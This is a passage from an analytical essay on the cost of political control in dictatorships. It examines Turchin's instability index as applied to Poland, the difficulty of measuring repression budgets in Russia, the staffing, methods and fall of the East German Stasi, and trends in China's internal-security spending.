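Critics can object that researchers who already know when a state collapsed may choose the measures that fit. Turchin measures fiscal distress by debt and distrust, for example, while Orlandi and colleagues use the deficit. Orlandi and colleagues did check one of their choices by replacing farmland with real wages, and the results barely changed. But farmland and real wages are closely correlated (0.77), so replacing one with the other was unlikely to change the results much.

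A successful forecast answers the charge of hindsight better than another fit to a past collapse. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, wrote that one can hope a theory will apply to new phenomena that nobody anticipated. In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade, and Turchin and Korotayev (2020) assessed that prediction in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, criticize the model in other respects but accept that it correctly predicted the American unrest. However, "growing instability" is vague, and a single decade can't show that the theory identified the right causes.

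The way the cases were chosen is a bigger problem than their number. Turchin told the Japan Economic Foundation, in its *261st Special Interview*, that his group had studied nearly 200 past societies that slid into crisis and came out of it. A sample made up only of crises can't show how often the same pressures pass without one. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap with societies that reformed under heavy pressure, which evidently leaves rulers some room to act. Russia, for example, reformed under such pressure in the 1860s, according to Orlandi and colleagues, and its dynasty lasted until the First World War.

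### A test on communist Poland

Stachowiak and Pasek ran their own test on a modern dictatorship, applying Turchin's version of the index to Poland from 1950 onwards. The index climbed steeply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked at about the time communism fell, which they call remarkable agreement with history. But when they examined why, they found many reasons to distrust the result.

They had no usable data on elites before the 1990s, so they relied on Turchin's equation, which estimates the elite share of the population from wages:

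**Yearly change in elite share = μ × (w₀ − w) ÷ w**

Here w is the relative wage, w₀ is the wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ sets how strongly people respond. Suppose μ is 0.1, w₀ is 1 and the relative wage stays at 0.8. The elite share then grows by 2.5 percentage points a year, and the equation doesn't cap it at 100%. For Poland, the equation gave an elite of 93% of the population around the end of communism. The result also depends heavily on μ. Turchin used 0.002 in his model of nineteenth-century America and 0.1 for the twentieth century. With the lower value, the same wage would add only 0.05 points a year.

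The index magnifies the error because it in effect counts the elite share twice, since a larger elite means both more rivals and a smaller income for each of them. Poland's elite factor rose almost 200-fold while the mass factor stayed nearly flat. Stachowiak and Pasek reject the implication that ordinary Poles hardly mattered in the decade of the Solidarity movement. They suggest that the equation may instead be tracking resentment about poor pay, which builds up over the years. They warn that unless the model is thoroughly revised, its success will look like a "just-so story".

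The Polish fiscal factor is no better as evidence about the cost of control. Stachowiak and Pasek had to leave out distrust, because opinion polls published under the communist government are worthless for measuring it, so the factor includes only the national debt. The debt grew tenfold, and the index follows it closely. But the index does not include what Poland spent on its police or on martial law in 1981. It also leaves out Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow and the weakening of the Soviet Union, on which Poland's rulers had depended.

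## How can spending on repression be measured?

Testing the argument about rising costs requires a figure for spending on political control. Turchin's index doesn't include one, and governments don't publish one.

The ideal measure of spending on repression is how much more a government spends than it would if it had nothing to fear from its own people. This excludes the ordinary spending on police, courts and prisons that any country needs, but includes the pay of informers and censors and the favours that keep generals loyal. Nobody can observe this amount directly, because it depends on what the government would have spent without that fear.

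Researchers have to estimate spending on repression from incomplete sources. Budgets give totals for broad headings such as public order. Headcounts, like the ones historians have for the East German Stasi, avoid the need to convert currencies, but they count a typist the same as a wiretapper. Procurement notices, in which a ministry invites companies to bid for a contract, can reveal the price of a single camera. They are one of the few direct sources on unit cost, but they don't show whether the cameras ever worked, and a secret service may buy equipment without issuing a notice.

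### Public order and military budgets

Many governments sort their spending by purpose, using an international classification. Its "public order and safety" division covers police, courts, prisons and fire brigades. Governments in the European Union spend about 1.7% of GDP on it. This division is the closest thing to a worldwide measure of internal-security spending, but it includes firefighting and divorce courts as well as secret police.

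Military spending has better records. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has compiled figures for the years since 1949. It includes paramilitary forces only when it judges them ready for military operations, according to its *Sources and methods*. A heavily armed gendarmerie can therefore count as military while riot police of the same size do not. SIPRI's estimate for China includes the People's Armed Police, which the Chinese finance ministry lists under public security. Adding SIPRI's estimate to the ministry's public security total therefore counts that force twice.

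SIPRI makes no estimate for a country that releases no official data. It leaves nine countries out of its world totals because their figures have been missing for years. They include Turkmenistan (since 1999), Eritrea (since 2003) and North Korea (since 2018), which are some of the most tightly controlled countries in the world, so the data are missing where they would be most useful. According to SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions*, figures are also rarely available for military money from outside the state budget, such as income from businesses run by the army or from special oil and mineral funds.

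The choice of denominator also affects the result. The Insider's *SIPRI report shows Russia's military spending rose to $190 billion in 2025* puts that spending at 7.5% of Russia's output and 20% of all state spending. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026), a study for SIPRI, also gives 7.5% of output, but 38% of spending, because Cooper divides by the federal budget alone. SIPRI's 20% is a share of federal, regional and local spending combined.

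### Counting forces and guards

Some researchers count security forces instead of measuring spending. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) introduced the State Security Forces dataset, which lists 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. It covers presidential guards, militarised police, militias and similar bodies, and records how each is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. Earlier datasets used inconsistent rules about which forces to include. De Bruin drew on more than 1,200 sources for the first 65 countries.

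The dataset is useful for studying how rulers set one force against another to prevent coups, but less useful for studying cost. A ruler who splits one force of 10,000 into two of 5,000 doubles the number of forces but may add almost nothing to spending. The data also end in 2010, before much of the recent growth in digital surveillance. A list of official forces can also miss gangs that work for a government without belonging to it. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013) introduced a separate database of these pro-government militias, some semi-official and others informal.

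The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev used a broader measure, "guard labour", the share of a country's workers whose job is to guard things. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, they found that this share had risen fivefold in the United States since 1890 and was the highest of any advanced industrial country. More unequal places also tended to have more guards.

A headcount like this includes private security, which state budgets leave out. But most guards protect shops, offices and warehouses from thieves. The measure puts the United States ahead of every other rich country, which reflects something about property and inequality but reveals very little about what a dictator spends to stay in office. The headcount suggests that guarding can take a growing share of labour as a society develops, which is at least consistent with the argument about rising costs.

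### Russia's partly secret budget

Russia's 2027 federal budget, which Vladimir Putin signed on 30 November 2026, includes $52.1 billion in planned spending on national security and law enforcement, according to Anews' *Russia allocates more than a third of 2027 federal spending to defense* (2026). That is about 4.3 trillion roubles at the exchange rate implied by the article's defence figures. The heading covers the interior ministry, the National Guard, the Investigative Committee, the leaders' bodyguards, the special services and the prisons, according to *Iwan Groźny by się ucieszył. Do Rosji wraca opricznina* (2025), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

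76.ru's *Путин подписал закон о федеральном бюджете* (2026) gives the budgets of three of these agencies. The interior ministry gets 1.71 trillion roubles, the National Guard 465 billion and the Investigative Committee 84 billion. That leaves about 2 trillion for everything else, including the FSB, the successor to the KGB. This figure is rough, because the agencies' budgets can include items, such as pensions, that belong under other headings.

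Rzeczpospolita's totals for 2023 and 2024, together with Cooper's figures for later years and for economic output, provide a short series for the whole budget heading. Output for 2027 can be inferred from the size of the planned deficit.

| Year | Security heading (trillion roubles) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.22 | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 3.38 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 3.45 | 1.6% |
| 2026 (plan) | 3.83 | 1.6% |
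| 2027 (plan) | 4.3 | 1.7% |

Spending rises by a third over these years, while its share of output ends slightly below where it began. Security's share of expected federal revenue, however, rose from 8.5% in the original 2025 budget to 9.4% by October of that year. The government had added only 10 billion roubles to the security total by then, but it had cut its revenue forecast from 40.3 to 36.6 trillion, largely because of lower oil and gas income. Under the plan for 2027, security's share reaches about 10%.

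These totals are public, but much of the detail is secret. The Main Directorate of Special Programmes, which protects the country's leaders and main state institutions, has an entirely classified budget. It shares a budget line with the emergencies ministry, so before the full-scale war in Ukraine one could work out its funding by subtracting the ministry's published share from the total. Cooper finds that this is no longer possible.

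Secret spending under larger headings can still be found by subtracting the open items in the budget law from the total that the finance ministry publishes at the end of December. In 2026 the total for "National defence" was 12.1 trillion roubles. The law itemised 2.9 trillion of that, and the other 9.2 trillion, about three-quarters, was secret. The 2027 budget seems no more open. Realnoe Vremya's *Расходы России на нацоборону в 2027 году вырастут более чем на 30%* lists defence pay, purchases and building work that add up to 2.1 trillion out of 17.15 trillion.

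The secret share of the whole budget has also grown. The Moscow Times' *War Spending Pushes Russia's Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High, Study Finds* (2026) reports that official documents disclosed 31.6 trillion roubles of spending in 2025. Cooper's provisional total for that year is 42.9 trillion, so about 26% was secret, up from 22.6% in 2023. Kluge's *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* found that the secret share reached 38.2% in the first quarter of 2026.

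Kluge estimates that 85% of the secret money goes to the military. The remaining 15% of that quarter's 4.9 trillion roubles is about 0.7 trillion, and some of it presumably pays for secret policing. If the military's true share were 80%, the remainder would be almost 1 trillion. The difference is about 25% of what the entire security heading receives in an average quarter, so a small error in the military estimate could hide a large change in spending on control.

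### When a change of label looks like a change of policy

Russia's final 2026 budget law allocated 810 billion roubles less to "National defence" and 735 billion more to "Social policy" than the draft had, while total spending stayed the same. On paper, this moved money from the army to pensioners and families.

But the final "Social policy" heading contained 594 billion roubles of secret spending, up from 242 billion in 2025, and Cooper considers this money clearly military. So at least part of the apparent shift was probably the same spending under a new label. It is impossible to tell from the published totals how large that part was.

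Internal security has the same problem. Cooper counts the National Guard and the FSB's border troops as military forces, although the budget puts them under security. By his estimates, they cost about 715 billion roubles in 2026, or 19% of the security heading. If the government moved both to the defence heading, reported spending on internal security would fall by almost a fifth, even if the forces themselves stayed the same.

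Comparing a new plan with the wrong version of an old one can also mislead. Fakti.bg's *Putin signs Russia's record military budget* reports that defence spending in 2027 will be about 32% higher than in 2026, using the 2026 draft as its baseline. Compared with the final 2026 law, the increase is 41%. Actual spending can also differ greatly from the plan. Kluge puts military spending in the first three months of 2026 at 5.9 trillion roubles, 40% of the amount Cooper found in the plan for the whole year.

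### Ordinary and political policing

Even a fully open budget would not show how much police work is political. Russia's interior ministry investigates burglaries, directs traffic and arrests demonstrators. Suppose its officers spend a tenth of their time on political cases, and three-tenths after a wave of protests. Political policing has tripled, but the budget is the same because officers spend less time on ordinary crime and traffic.

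Observers can just as easily overestimate spending on repression. If a city hires more detectives because crime is rising, foreign observers may mistake the larger budget for a sign of growing repression. To separate ordinary policing from repression, researchers need records of officers' time or of the cases they handled. Such records usually become available, if at all, after a regime has fallen.

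### Costs and gains outside the security budget

A government can make other people pay for control. A telephone company that has to store its customers' messages buys the servers itself and passes the expense on in its prices. A university pays the official who reports on its students. An informant may work for nothing because he hopes for a promotion or fears losing his job. None of this appears in the police budget, so a regime can seem to be spending less on control when it has only shifted the expense to others.

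Costs can also move between levels of government. In November 2025 Putin ordered some reservists to guard important facilities against Ukrainian drones and missiles. Cooper expects regional budgets to pay for them at first. A researcher who looked only at federal security spending would miss that initial cost.

Some repression brings in money. Rzeczpospolita reports that seizures led by Russian prosecutors transferred private companies and other assets worth 2.4 trillion roubles to the state. That is about 70% of spending under the budget's security heading in 2025, though the seizures took place over a longer period. The budget shows the cost of the prosecutors and police without subtracting such gains. It also omits the investment the country loses when owners fear their assets will be seized next.

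### The effect of rising wages

Control has mostly been work done by people, and their pay tends to follow wages in the rest of the economy. A factory worker with better machines produces more and earns more. The police have to raise pay as well or their recruits will go to the factory, even if a policeman watches no more suspects than before. (Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day.)

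A country that employs 100,000 officers at 10,000 a year each has a payroll of 1 billion. If their pay rises with wages at 5% a year while prices rise 2%, the payroll reaches 2.65 billion after twenty years. Adjusted for prices, that is a 79% increase, even though the number of officers and the work they do have not changed.

SIPRI adjusts military spending for consumer prices because it wants to measure what else the money could have bought. This suits its purpose, but when military pay rises faster than prices, adjusted spending can rise even if the armed forces haven't grown. A researcher who wants to know whether a state is buying more control should adjust for police wages instead, or count officers.

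Rising wages have made each hour of surveillance more expensive. If wages and revenue both grow 5% a year, the same amount of surveillance takes the same share of revenue. If wages grow faster than revenue, that share rises even if the state controls nobody new. Russia may have been in that position in 2025, when its economy ministry forecast that real wages would grow by 3.4% and output by only 1%.

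This effect gives some support to the argument that control is becoming more expensive, since it applies to any kind of control that depends on human labour. On its own, though, it makes control unaffordable only if economic growth doesn't raise government revenue.

### What low spending can mean

A state may spend little on its police because it is efficient, because it is too weak to collect taxes or send officers beyond the capital, or because an earlier massacre left its people so frightened that a few policemen are enough. All three kinds of state could report spending 1% of output, but their futures would differ greatly.

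SIPRI warns of a similar problem with military spending, which measures what a country adds to its forces each year but not what it already has. Russian military spending fell sharply after 1991, but the country kept the Soviet nuclear arsenal. A regime can likewise keep using old prisons, files and memories of terror at little cost. Its budget would then understate what it spent to gain control, and perhaps what it will have to spend to keep control once those memories fade.

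### Comparing countries

Russia plans to spend 1.7% of output on security, about the same share as European Union governments spend on public order and safety, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The Russian figure covers only the federal government and includes the secret services and the National Guard, while the European one covers every level of government and includes all the courts. Even if both used the same definition, it would still be unclear how much of each total was spent on watching political opponents.

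Even with better data, a comparison between countries would not be evidence of a rising burden. Suppose the richer and more complex of fifty dictatorships spent a larger share of output on security. That share might have grown as each country developed. But the richer dictatorships might instead have more oil and buy more police because they can afford to, even if the share in each country has not changed for decades.

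SIPRI recommends its figures mainly for tracking one country over time, because it tries to keep each country's definition constant. Security spending should be measured the same way. If most dictatorships spent a steady share of revenue on security for decades while their economies became more complex, that would be strong evidence against a general law of rising costs. Researchers would have to include regimes that fell, since a sample of survivors leaves out those that could no longer pay. They would also have to check that the share hadn't stayed steady because governments required telephone companies and universities to do more of the surveillance.

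## What did the East German Stasi cost, and what did it achieve?

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and foreign intelligence service. It served the ruling Socialist Unity Party from 1950 until citizens occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90. They saved a large part of its files, so historians can count its staff and see what they did.

*Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, by the historian Jens Gieseke, uses the ministry's personnel returns to put the Stasi's staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989, or about 0.55% of the population. Western experts had estimated about 25,000 in the 1980s. Erich Honecker, who led the party from 1971 to 1989, claimed that his security minister, Erich Mielke, had told him 35,000, though Gieseke finds it hard to believe that Honecker didn't know the true number.

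### Staff and money

| Year | Full-time staff as recorded | Comparable staff | Comparable staff as share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,700 (estimate) | 2,700 | 0.01% |
| 1960 | 18,471 | 18,471 | 0.11% |
| 1970 | 43,311 | 35,387 | 0.21% |
| 1980 | 75,138 | 65,056 | 0.39% |
| 1989 | 91,015 | 77,471 | 0.47% |

The ministry's statistics include its guard regiment only from 1963 and its full-time informants only from 1986, so the comparable figures leave out both. On that basis, the number of staff grew by more than 6% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, while the population shrank slightly. Growth fell to about 2% a year in the 1980s.

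The ministry's spending is harder to trace than its staff numbers. Mielke's officials drew up their own plans, and the State Planning Commission had to give their requests priority in the national plan. In February 1989 the commission's chairman asked Mielke for the total cost of his staff. Mielke objected, and two senior party secretaries declared the request void, so the country's chief planner was evidently not supposed to work out what political control cost.

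The trend can still be estimated for the early decades. Statistisches Amt der DDR's *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1990* (1990) lists state spending of 24.1 billion marks in 1950, 49.5 billion in 1960 and 70 billion in 1970. State spending rose 41% in the 1960s, while the comparable count of Stasi staff rose 92%. If the cost per employee stayed the same, the Stasi's share of state spending more than tripled in the 1950s and grew by about a third in the 1960s. Rising pay would make the increase steeper.

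The Stasi's cost is easier to judge from its share of the workforce. At the end, it employed about 1% of East Germany's roughly nine million workers. If each employee cost three times as much as an average worker, including buildings, cars and equipment, the Stasi would have used resources equal to about 3% of the country's wage bill. That is a lot for one secret service, though some of it paid for spies abroad, bodyguards and passport checks, which many countries have.

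### How the officers spent their time

Few of the Stasi's staff did the work people imagine secret policemen doing. In an internal analysis from the 1980s, which Gieseke reproduces, the officers who recruited informants and worked on political cases made up 15% of staff. If that share held in 1989, there were some 13,700 of them. Guards made up 22%, typists almost 7% and other support workers about 14%.

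Stasi officers spent much of their day on informants. An officer had to pick a candidate, check his background, persuade or pressure him, meet him regularly in a safe flat and write up each meeting. In the headquarters department for opposition, churches and culture, more than 200 of the 461 employees ran informants in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi Records Archive. The department had a little over 1,500 informants, or about seven for each of these officers.

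The Stasi inspected mail systematically. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi men in postal uniforms sat in hidden rooms in 15 sorting offices and compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses. They looked more closely at all international mail, letters to and from East Berlin and the district capitals, and letters posted along the transit roads. Couriers took the selected letters to Stasi buildings, where other officers steamed them open, copied them and resealed them. They usually had twelve hours before the post office took over the letters. The officers also kept a card index of who wrote to whom, which they could fill in from the envelopes alone.

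From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used machines to open and close letters. The machines saved time on handling, but someone still had to read each letter and decide whether it mattered. Between 1979 and 1983 the postal control staff grew by 41.5%, while the ministry as a whole grew by 14%. This may have been a rebound effect, in which faster handling led the Stasi to open more letters, but a rise in the volume of mail could also explain it. Only yearly counts of opened letters could distinguish between the two explanations.

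The Stasi could collect far more than it could read. Its post control had 2,192 officers in October 1989. If all of them had done nothing but read for eight hours a day, at five minutes a letter, they would have finished about 210,000 letters a day, or one for every 78 inhabitants. That would have left nobody to sort, copy or file. Automated reading would loosen the limit on how much could be read.

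Telephone tapping had the same problem, since an hour of conversation takes about an hour to hear and more time to write up. The tapping department's staff almost quadrupled between 1968 and 1982.

The Stasi also used its staff for *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", its term for covert harassment. Officers spread rumours about a dissident, arranged failures at work or set friends against one another, so that a group fell apart without a trial. Some historians have suggested that this method helps explain the growth of the staff in the 1970s, because it takes more work than an arrest. Gieseke treats the idea as a hypothesis, and the ministry's papers mostly refer only to a "high need" for personnel. If the hypothesis is right, silencing an opponent came to take more work partly because the regime wanted good relations with the West and had to avoid scandal, and the complexity of East German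 society had little to do with it.

### Why the number of informants is disputed

According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's standard figure is about 189,000 informants in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens, and about 620,000 over the whole period from 1950. Unlike the full-time staff, the informant network grew especially fast at times of trouble inside the country.

The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk challenged the official total of Stasi informants in his book *Stasi konkret* (2013). A parliamentary paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2013) compares the book's figure of 109,000 active informants with the official 189,000. He asked whether two groups belong in the count. The first is people registered as providing safe flats, although Stasi officers had often rented the flats themselves. The second is "social collaborators for security", many of whom had jobs in which they would have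 dealt with the Stasi openly anyway.

The BStU, the agency in charge of the Stasi files, tested these objections on samples in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS in der IM-Statistik* (2014). Its researchers looked up 872 files on safe flats and meeting places and could use 502. In 49% of those, no civilian had signed up as a helper, compared with 20% in the ministry's own statistics for 1988. In autumn 1989, officers may have destroyed the files of real helpers first, which would make the sample misleading.

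For the other group, the researchers read all 144 surviving files from the town of Nordhausen that were active at the end of 1988. Thirteen contained no reports and 51 dealt only with official business, but 43 of the collaborators had also reported on people or events from their free time. BStU kept both groups in the total because it saw no sound way to subtract only the doubtful entries.

The same report identifies a problem that may matter more, which is that the statistics always included many informants who did nothing and whose files lay untouched for long periods. Officers could register new informants faster than they could use them. Each of the roughly 13,700 case officers would have had about fourteen informants if the total was 189,000, and about eight if it was 109,000. Any estimate of what an informant cost therefore depends on which informants one counts, and the same will be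 true in China.

### Did the Stasi get less for each new officer?

Gieseke found no direct link between Stasi hiring and actual threats to the regime. The Berlin Wall made the regime more secure in 1961, yet recruitment continued. The staff grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when East Germany was winning international recognition. Recognition did create some work for the Stasi, because it brought in diplomats, journalists and millions of western visitors. The counter-espionage department, which watched them, grew by 286% in those years.

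Other growth is harder to connect with any danger. Over the same period the ministry's personnel administration grew by 406%, compared with 123% for the ministry as a whole and 78% for the department that dealt with opposition and the churches. That department's predecessor had 139 employees at headquarters in 1954. By 1989 the department had 461, a little over three times as many, while total headquarters staff had grown about twelvefold (though the earlier total leaves out foreign intelligence). Even including the district offices, this branch employed fewer than 1,500 people, or 1.6% of the Stasi.

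These figures fit Downs's point that an apparatus of control needs a further apparatus to manage it. They also suggest diminishing returns, since each new recruit added administrative work and a shrinking share of the staff did the core work against opponents. But other departments watched factories, railways and the army, and might have found opponents there. Staff numbers by department also measure effort rather than results.

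What the Stasi achieved is much harder to measure than what it cost. In June 1953, when it had about a tenth of its later staff, a workers' uprising surprised the regime, and Soviet tanks put the uprising down. There was no revolt of that size again until 1989, when a far larger Stasi failed to stop one. The Stasi may have prevented revolt in the years between, or most of its growth may have been a waste because the Wall, the Soviet army and subsidised rents kept the country quiet.

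Fear makes it even harder to tell what the Stasi achieved. The foreword to BStU's *Stasi raus es ist aus* stresses that the Stasi had created a feeling of being everywhere and apparently all-powerful. If people kept quiet because they believed this, the ten-thousandth informant was useful because of the rumour that there were so many, and no case file would record that effect. To measure it, a researcher would need to know how East Germans would have behaved under a Stasi half the size, which the regime never tested.

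### The damage to trust

Surveillance can also lower the income of the society that pays for it. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) looked for this loss in the years after reunification. They could not simply compare heavily and lightly watched counties, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already distrustful or poor.

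The economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Each district had its own Stasi administration, so two counties with similar people and jobs could have different numbers of informants. If trust after 1990 is lower on the more heavily watched side, surveillance is a likely cause. The economists combined this comparison with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect trust only by changing the number of informants. They found that counties with more informants had persistently lower trust, both in other people and in institutions.

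Earlier versions of the study give more detail on the economic effects. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015) compared changes within the same counties over time. It found fewer patents per person, less self-employment, higher unemployment and larger population losses where spying had been denser. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) also found less social activity, and traced the economic effects through the 1990s and 2000s.

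The design is a clever answer to the obvious objection, but it depends on the disputed registers. If one district office kept more idle informants on its books than its neighbour, the study would count them as active and probably understate the effect of each real informant. Places on either side of a border can also differ for other reasons, for example when the border now divides federal states, which have had different policies since 1990. A comparison between counties cannot detect harm that surveillance did equally everywhere.

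These losses appeared after the regime fell, in a market economy, where a distrustful person may hesitate to start a firm. East Germany allowed very little private business, so it had less of such activity to lose. The study makes it plausible that surveillance also hurt the planned economy, as Dahl would have expected, but it doesn't measure how much revenue the regime lost before 1989.

### Why the regime fell in 1989

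If the expense of surveillance had brought down East Germany, the Stasi should have been running short of money or people before the end, and there is some evidence that it was. On 25 January 1983 Mielke suspended his ministry's plans for expansion and ordered that staff numbers should in principle rise no further. He cited the strained economy, cuts in planned funds and the small number of young people reaching working age. He also warned that so large a staff was itself a security risk, which is an agency cost. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, and staff numbers levelled off after another attempt to halt growth in 1986.

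So the burden of control rose little in the several years before the revolution. Economic limits led the regime to restrict Stasi hiring, but it did not have to dismiss officers or stop opening letters. On 31 October 1989, two weeks after Honecker's fall, the Stasi had 758 more employees than at the end of 1988.

Foreign debt was a greater threat to the state's solvency. Since the early 1970s the regime had spent heavily on housing, cheap rents, childcare and pensions. The Stasi-Mediathek explains that the regime funded this by borrowing more, investing too little, letting factories wear out and damaging the environment. In 1983 and 1984 the West German government guaranteed two bank loans together worth almost two billion Deutschmarks, most of which East Germany kept on deposit with western banks.

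Shrinking the Stasi would have done little about this debt, because its officers earned East German marks and the creditors wanted western currency. Some repression brought that currency in. In 1984 and 1985, West Germany paid about 95,000 Deutschmarks each to free 4,905 political prisoners, or some 466 million in total. Stasi officers also took about 32 million from letters between 1984 and 1989.

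Debt made the regime dependent on western goodwill, which a massacre would have put at risk. The end came so suddenly in 1989 for other reasons. By then Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the party as they had in 1953. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past armed police and soldiers. The commanders let them march, and a month later the Wall was open.

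The Stasi knew about the opposition groups and was well informed about the troubles of the 1989 economic plan. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Mielke's deputy Rudi Mittig had told the heads of the district departments to contain the opposition with informants, fines and help from other state bodies. Such methods can wear down a small church group, but faced with 70,000 people on a ring road, the regime could only shoot or give way, and more informants would not have changed that.

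The Stasi took a growing share of East Germany's labour for three decades, until the economy could no longer support the Stasi's earlier rate of growth. This supports part of the argument about the rising cost of political control, but the regime could live with that limit, and the cost did not ruin the state. The regime fell with its secret police almost fully staffed, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its support and East Germany's leaders had proved unwilling to use the force they still had.

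## Has China's security spending outgrown its means?

East Germany's secret police grew faster than the state's budget in the 1950s and 1960s. China has a far larger economy to pay for its police. Every year it publishes a figure for spending on "public security", which covers the police, prosecutors, courts, the justice ministry and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that guards important sites and puts down riots. In 2011 this figure passed the official defence budget for the first time, and many commentators concluded that the Communist Party feared its own people more than any foreign army.

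The comparison with defence spending is weaker than it looks. European Union governments together also spent more on public order than on defence at the time, and few people took this as a sign that they feared their voters. China's official defence figure is also too low. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* (2025) reports that leading unofficial estimates put actual spending 30 to 40% higher.

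China used to spend more on public security than on defence, but the order has since reversed. In 2025 it spent 1.785 trillion yuan on defence, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), and had planned to spend 1.545 trillion on public security. This change doesn't show that the party has stopped worrying about its people.

### Security as a share of spending, revenue and output

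China's reported spending on internal security rose from 711.2 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, or a little over 7% a year. Average urban wages rose at least as fast, so higher pay probably accounts for much of the increase. The rest of the government budget grew at about the same rate, so security's share of all government spending barely changed, from 5.6% in 2012 to 5.5% in 2022. The share had risen somewhat since the early 1990s, but it stayed between 5 and 7%.

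The national budget plan for 2025 allocates 5.2% of its 29.7 trillion yuan to security, according to the newspaper reporter 朱 (2025). The table's output figure for that year, 140.2 trillion yuan, comes from the national statistics bureau's annual bulletin (国家统计局, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*, 2026). Revenue here means taxes and other general revenue, excluding land sales and social insurance.

| Year | Internal security (billion yuan) | Share of government spending | Share of general revenue | Share of output |
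|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 711 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 1,440 | 5.5% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 2025 (plan) | 1,545 | 5.2% | 7.0% | 1.1% |

China's security spending fell slightly as a share of output but rose as a share of revenue, because the government now collects a smaller share of output as revenue and borrows much more. General revenue covered about 93% of general spending in 2012 and 74% under the plan for 2025. If revenue had kept pace with output since 2012, security would have taken only about 5% of revenue in 2025.

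So the argument about rising costs gets little help from these totals. Between 2012 and 2025 China became richer, more urban and far more connected, and the reported cost of controlling it grew more slowly than the economy. The state has a problem with its revenue, but the police did not cause it. (The last row is also a plan, and total government spending in 2025 came in at 96.8% of the budget.)

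### The central budget and the national total

Some reports of Chinese security spending mistake the central government's spending for the national total. The annual budget report puts the central government's own public security spending at 243.8 billion yuan in 2025 and plans 258.3 billion for 2026. Central spending is about a sixth of the national total, because provinces, cities and counties pay for most policing. A jump in the central figure may mean only that Beijing has taken over costs the provinces used to pay.

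Translation can also introduce errors, because Chinese budgets use *yi* (hundreds of millions), which are easily mistaken for billions. Chinascope's *Growth in Beijing's "Stability Maintenance" Spending Decelerates* (2024) gives planned security spending for 2024 as 2,276.62 billion yuan. This is apparently the central government figure of 2,276.62 *yi*, or 227.7 billion yuan, made ten times too large. Taken at face value, it would put security spending far above defence spending and at 8% of all government spending.

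### What the total leaves out

The security heading excludes the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage abroad and secret policing at home. Its budget is secret, and it has become much more prominent under Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012. The heading also excludes the party's political-legal commissions, which direct the police and courts at every level of government.

A third omission dates from 2018, when the government created a Ministry of Emergency Management and moved the Armed Police's firefighters and forest guards into it. This took them out of the official security budget, so that budget's slow growth between 2018 and 2021 does not by itself show that the state had reached a limit. The border guards moved from the Armed Police to the ordinary police, which did not change the total.

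The Armed Police figures show how much moving units to other budgets can distort spending trends. The force's reported spending fell from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019, yet the same official table lists a rise of 18.7% for 2019. Both figures can be right if the ministry recalculated 2018 spending for the smaller force, at about 104 billion. In that case, roughly half of the old budget had moved elsewhere, and spending on the remaining units rose by 18.7%. The force's spending reached 156.2 billion by 2023, according to CEIC's *China Final Account*.

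The emergency ministry spent 68.5 billion yuan in 2022. Adding all of it back to security spending would raise security's share of government spending that year from 5.5% to about 5.8%. That is an upper limit, since the ministry also took over work that had never been under the security heading. With the full amount added, the share would have risen slightly since 2012 instead of falling slightly.

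Beijing has also sold special bonds worth 700 to 800 billion yuan a year for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". Counting them as internal security spending would increase the 2025 total by half, but this is harder to justify because most of the money in the latest round apparently went on railways, roads and airports.

The secret ministry's missing budget is a more serious gap. If it grew much faster than the rest of security spending, the true burden could have risen while the published share stayed flat. But raising the 2022 share from 5.5% to 7% would take nearly 400 billion yuan of missing spending, almost half of what the ordinary police received.

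### Informants and unpaid work

Much surveillance work never appears in a budget. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimated the number of informants from local yearbooks, in which most of China's nearly 3,000 counties report their achievements and sometimes inadvertently disclose sensitive figures. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), a China Leadership Monitor interview about his book of the same name, he estimates that the most general type of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

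At the upper end of Pei's range, China's informant network is about as dense as the Stasi's was by the official count, but China has far fewer professionals relative to its population. Pei calculates that a secret police proportionally as large as the Stasi would need about 8.5 million people, while China has only about 2 million uniformed police of every kind.

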